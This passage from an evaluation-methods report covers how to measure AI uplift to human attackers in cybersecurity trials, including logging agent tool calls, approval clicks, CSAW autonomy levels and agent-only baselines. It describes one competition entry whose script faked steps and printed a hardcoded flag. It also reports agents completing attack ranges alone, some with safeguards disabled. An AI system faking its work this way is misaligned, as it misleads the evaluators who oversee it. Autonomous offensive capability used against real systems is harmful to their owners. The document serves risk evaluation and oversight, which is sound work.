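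$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is what the group $S$ achieves without the others.

In the example, the completion rate is 30 per cent for participants alone and 40 per cent for participants with the assistant. The chat assistant alone completes nothing, because nobody types its commands. If the participant is counted first, the participant adds 30 points and the assistant adds ten. If the assistant is counted first, it adds nothing and the participant adds 40. Averaging the two orders credits the participant with 35 points and the assistant with five, which is half the measured uplift of ten points.

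Those five points depend on assuming that the assistant cannot act alone. If researchers instead used the 20 per cent completion rate of the same model running its own commands, the assistant's credit would rise to 15 points and the participant's would fall to 25, with no change in what happened in the trial.

The split of credit also depends on what researchers count as a contributor. Suppose a novice needed both the model's plan and its exact command to succeed, and the model would have achieved nothing without the novice. If the novice and the model are the two contributors, each receives half the credit. If researchers count the plan and the command separately, the novice receives only a third, as do the plan and the command.

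The Shapley value is the only method of dividing credit that satisfies four reasonable rules: the shares add up to the total, contributors who always add the same amount receive equal shares, anyone who never adds anything receives none, and credit for two tasks combined is the sum of the credit for each. But these rules don't determine who counts as a contributor or what each could do alone. Those decisions are partly conventions, and more data from the same trial won't settle them.

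Dividing credit is also unnecessary for many decisions. A government estimating how many more people could complete an attack needs to know the uplift, and a developer deciding whether to block a type of reply needs to know the effect of withholding it. If researchers do report a percentage of credit, they should list the contributors they counted and what they assumed each could achieve without the others.

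## When the assistant runs the commands itself

To run a command, an agent's model writes a structured request called a tool call. Software runs the command and returns the output to the model. Each call normally has an identifier that also appears on its result. Researchers who save the calls and results can use these identifiers to link every command the agent ran to the model output that contained it, without having to match timestamps or text.

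Determining what the participant contributed is harder. If the agent searches for backup files, the participant's instructions can show who proposed the search. A participant who wrote "Look for old backups in the website's folder" proposed it themselves, whereas one who wrote "Find the flag on this server" left that choice to the model.

Long sessions can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so some agents drop old messages or replace them with summaries. Researchers should save the full original messages, because a summary could omit a participant's early hint.

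### Recording the person's part

| What the person does | What to save | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives instructions | Every message, and any standing instructions written before the session | Crediting the model with the participant's plan |
| Approves or rejects a command | The command displayed, the decision, its time, and any automatic-approval setting | Treating an automatic approval as a decision |
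| Interrupts the agent | The time, what was running, and the next message | Concluding that the agent left a dead end unaided |
| Edits a command or script | The versions before and after | Crediting the model with the participant's correction |
| Supplies a file | Its contents and source | Crediting the model with information from the file |
| Types commands in a second terminal | A log of the whole machine, not just the agent | Missing the participant's work altogether |

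The second terminal is the easiest to overlook. If a participant changes a setting there by hand, the agent's log may contain only a command that failed and then worked for no apparent reason. A command hook might record what the participant types but miss the agent's commands, because agents often use shells that don't load the hook. The operating system's record of started programs covers both the participant and the agent. If it includes which program started each one, researchers can separate the agent's commands from the participant's.

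Labels such as "autonomous" are a poor substitute for these records. Tang and colleagues call the NeuroGrid competition AI-only, while Help Net Security reports that humans oversaw its AI teams, and neither account describes what the overseers did.

### What an approval click means

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. A click shows that the participant allowed the command, but not why. They may have understood it, trusted the model, or just wanted to continue. People in the university competition accepted most suggestions quickly even in a chat, and a button makes accepting easier still.

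The time someone takes to click "approve" can sometimes rule out careful reading. Someone who approves a 60-line script after two seconds can't have read it all. But a two-minute delay doesn't show that they read it, since they might have been doing something else.

Approval is also weak evidence that the participant chose the step. The agent usually presents one command, so the participant is choosing between running it and stopping, and may have had no alternative in mind. A participant who rejects a command and tells the agent to examine a different machine has clearly made a choice. Coders should record approval as permission and use the participant's instructions to decide who proposed the step.

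Researchers could test how closely participants check the assistant's commands by occasionally inserting a harmless but pointless one, such as a search of an empty folder. If participants approve 97 per cent of ordinary commands and 95 per cent of pointless ones, their approval is almost no evidence that a command made sense to them. Participants would have to agree to the tests beforehand, and knowing about them could make people more careful than usual. It would be better to run the tests in separate sessions from those that measure uplift.

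### Three levels of autonomy at CSAW

CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event, has already done much of this record-keeping. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes its 2025 competition, in which teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges with language models. Teams could work at any of three levels of autonomy, each with its own required logs.

| Level | The person's role | Required records | Teams | Reported mean solves |
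|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Works with the model through prompts and often runs the tools | Complete conversations, intermediate output and a short report | 17 | 2.7 |
| Autonomous | Builds and starts the agent, and may monitor or stop it, but can't guide it | The agent's unaltered record of reasoning, actions and results, with its code | 2 | 5.5 |
| Hybrid | Shares the work with the agent, with explicit hand-off points | Conversations, the agent's record and code | 3 | 7.7 |

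Judges gave no credit for a correct flag if the records didn't show how the team had found it. The organisers identified eight invalid submissions across 2024 and 2025. In one, a script carried out several plausible steps and then printed a flag that was already written into its code. In another, a person had told a supposedly autonomous agent which weaknesses to look for and how to exploit them. Someone reading only the agent's commands would have thought it had worked this out itself.

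The difference in solves doesn't show that autonomy caused better results. Xi and colleagues warn that teams using more autonomous methods probably had more security experience and engineering skill, and there were only five such teams. Their counts for individual challenges also add up to 54 solves for the human-in-the-loop teams, which is 3.2 per team, not 2.7.

The averages exclude the 16 of 38 teams that had no valid solves. If all 16 worked through chat, including them would lower the human-in-the-loop average from 3.2 to 1.6.

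Xi and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label 48 human-in-the-loop conversations by how much control the person kept over finding the weakness and planning the solution. It classed 29 (60 per cent) as led by the model. Two people reviewed 15 of the conversations together and agreed with 12 of the labels. With so few conversations checked, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 93 per cent. The same scale could still be used to describe the person's part in an agent session.

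### Pair hacking

During the university competition, Tang and colleagues ran four agents on the same challenges, each with three Claude models. Participants could also use these models through the chat assistant. The agents had up to three attempts per challenge. The best of the 12 agent-model combinations solved 12 of 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours in total and cost just under $100.

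Its developers then retried the five challenges it had failed, using a mode that let a person watch and step in, which they called pair hacking. They solved two more, raising the score to 5,700, which would have won the competition. Challenges were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, so the extra 800 points must have come from one easy and one medium challenge.

In one of these solves, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that its machine couldn't display. A person with reverse-engineering experience stepped in three times. They told the agent to study the program without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to inspect more of the code. Supplying the file removed an obstacle in the test setup, but the other two interventions depended on knowing where to look next. An analyst who divided credit by counting commands would give the person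 almost none.

The agent also got another attempt, so one or both solves might not have needed a person. If it had a 20 per cent chance of solving each of the five challenges on a further attempt, it would solve at least two about 26 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent chance, it would do so about 8 per cent of the time. The helpers were the agent's developers, and a novice might not have recognised the dead end.

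Researchers can test a particular intervention more directly with agents than with people. They can save the state of the machine and the conversation just before the person steps in, then rerun the agent from that point many times, with and without the person's message. Suppose the agent reaches the next step in 14 of 20 runs with the message and 5 of 20 without it. The message raised the success rate by an estimated 45 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 28 points. This method requires the same model version to remain available. It also measures only the effect of sending that message at that point, since a person who hadn't sent it might have noticed the problem and stepped in later.

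A short hint can save a lot of work. SC Media reports a test in which an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding a weakness that a human analyst found in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that agents tended to repeat a method after it failed, while people were better at changing approach.

People may still add more in reverse engineering than in other categories. It was the only category in which Tang and colleagues' human teams had a higher solve rate than the agents. At CSAW, the two autonomous teams solved none of the three reverse-engineering challenges, while the three hybrid teams had four solves out of a possible nine. These numbers are very small, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

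### How far agents get alone

In RAND's original trial, nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains, even with a 2025 chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues later retested the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Their prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and people stepped in only to deal with unresponsive processes.

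Sperisen and colleagues, who published the retest in June 2026, conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That seems likely for many people, but the researchers operated the agent themselves. A novice might wait an hour for a process that had frozen, or stop a slow scan that was working. A trial with novices would show how often they make such mistakes.

In the retest, one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same practice network. If researchers don't restore the network between runs, they can credit an agent, or the person directing it, with work left over from an earlier session.

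The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as simulated networks that experts built to contain attack chains. AISI's hardest range in December 2026, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted route to the goal. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

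GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Apart from the disabled safeguards, these runs were easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. However, according to Help Net Security, AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

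AISI didn't measure how much the models help a human attacker. Completion rates on this range would be a poor way to measure that for GPT-6.2 Astra, because it succeeded in all 12 runs alone. A person could still make the attack faster or cheaper. A human contribution could be easier to detect in a trial with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never completed the range alone.

### Do chat trials from 2025 still apply?

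Completion rates from chat trials still apply to people who use a chatbot and type the commands themselves, but they are no longer a sound estimate of what people can do with agents. RAND also used newer models in the retest, so the retest alone can't show how much of the change comes from letting the model run commands.

In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the agents and the chat assistant used the same models, and the best agent outscored all but one human team. Running commands therefore seems to matter even without a better model. But teams were not randomly assigned to chat or an agent, and the supporting software made a large difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the four agents solved between 3 and 12 of the 17 challenges.

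Many people may still prefer chat. Of the 22 CSAW teams in the averages, 17 worked through chat, although autonomous entries could earn bonus credit. Schachner and Wachter surveyed 29 people who had tried challenges from an Austrian hacking competition, and about 10 per cent used autonomous agents. These small samples consist mostly of students and hobbyists, and habits could have changed since.

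Trials of current AI assistance should therefore let participants use agents as well as chat, and record which they choose. Security companies have already begun to change their tests. Forescout first tested whether inexperienced people could find and exploit weaknesses by prompting chatbots. According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, Forescout later ran the same test using agents with shell access.

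### Adding an agent-only group

Agent-only runs can't measure uplift because no person takes part, but an agent-only group can help measure what people add. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) provides some precedent, as it compared agents with ten professionals and recorded the sessions.

Here are invented results for a trial with such a group:

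| Group | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 10% |
| People with the agent | 80% |
| Agent alone, with a standard instruction | 70% |

Uplift is 70 percentage points, the difference between the first two groups. People added ten points to what the agent achieved alone, but that is an average and could include both help and harm. In 100 sessions, for example, people might have rescued 15 runs that would have failed and spoiled five that would have succeeded. If people with the agent had completed only 60 per cent, they would have made the agent's results worse on average.

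Agent runs are easy to repeat, but repeating them can improve the estimate only so much. With 50 participants and 50 agent-only runs, the ten-point difference has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 17 points. With 500 agent-only runs, the margin falls to 12 points, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 50 participants.

The agent-only group should use the same model, software, time limit and budget as the participants' agent. The standard instruction should be the challenge text that participants receive, because a carefully written prompt would include the researchers' expertise. Software should restart frozen processes by a fixed rule, so that nobody has to judge when to step in.

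The number of attempts also has to match. An agent that succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. If participants had time for only one attempt, comparing their results with the 78 per cent figure would suggest that they had made the agent less successful, even if they had raised its chance of success on that attempt from 40 to 60 per cent.
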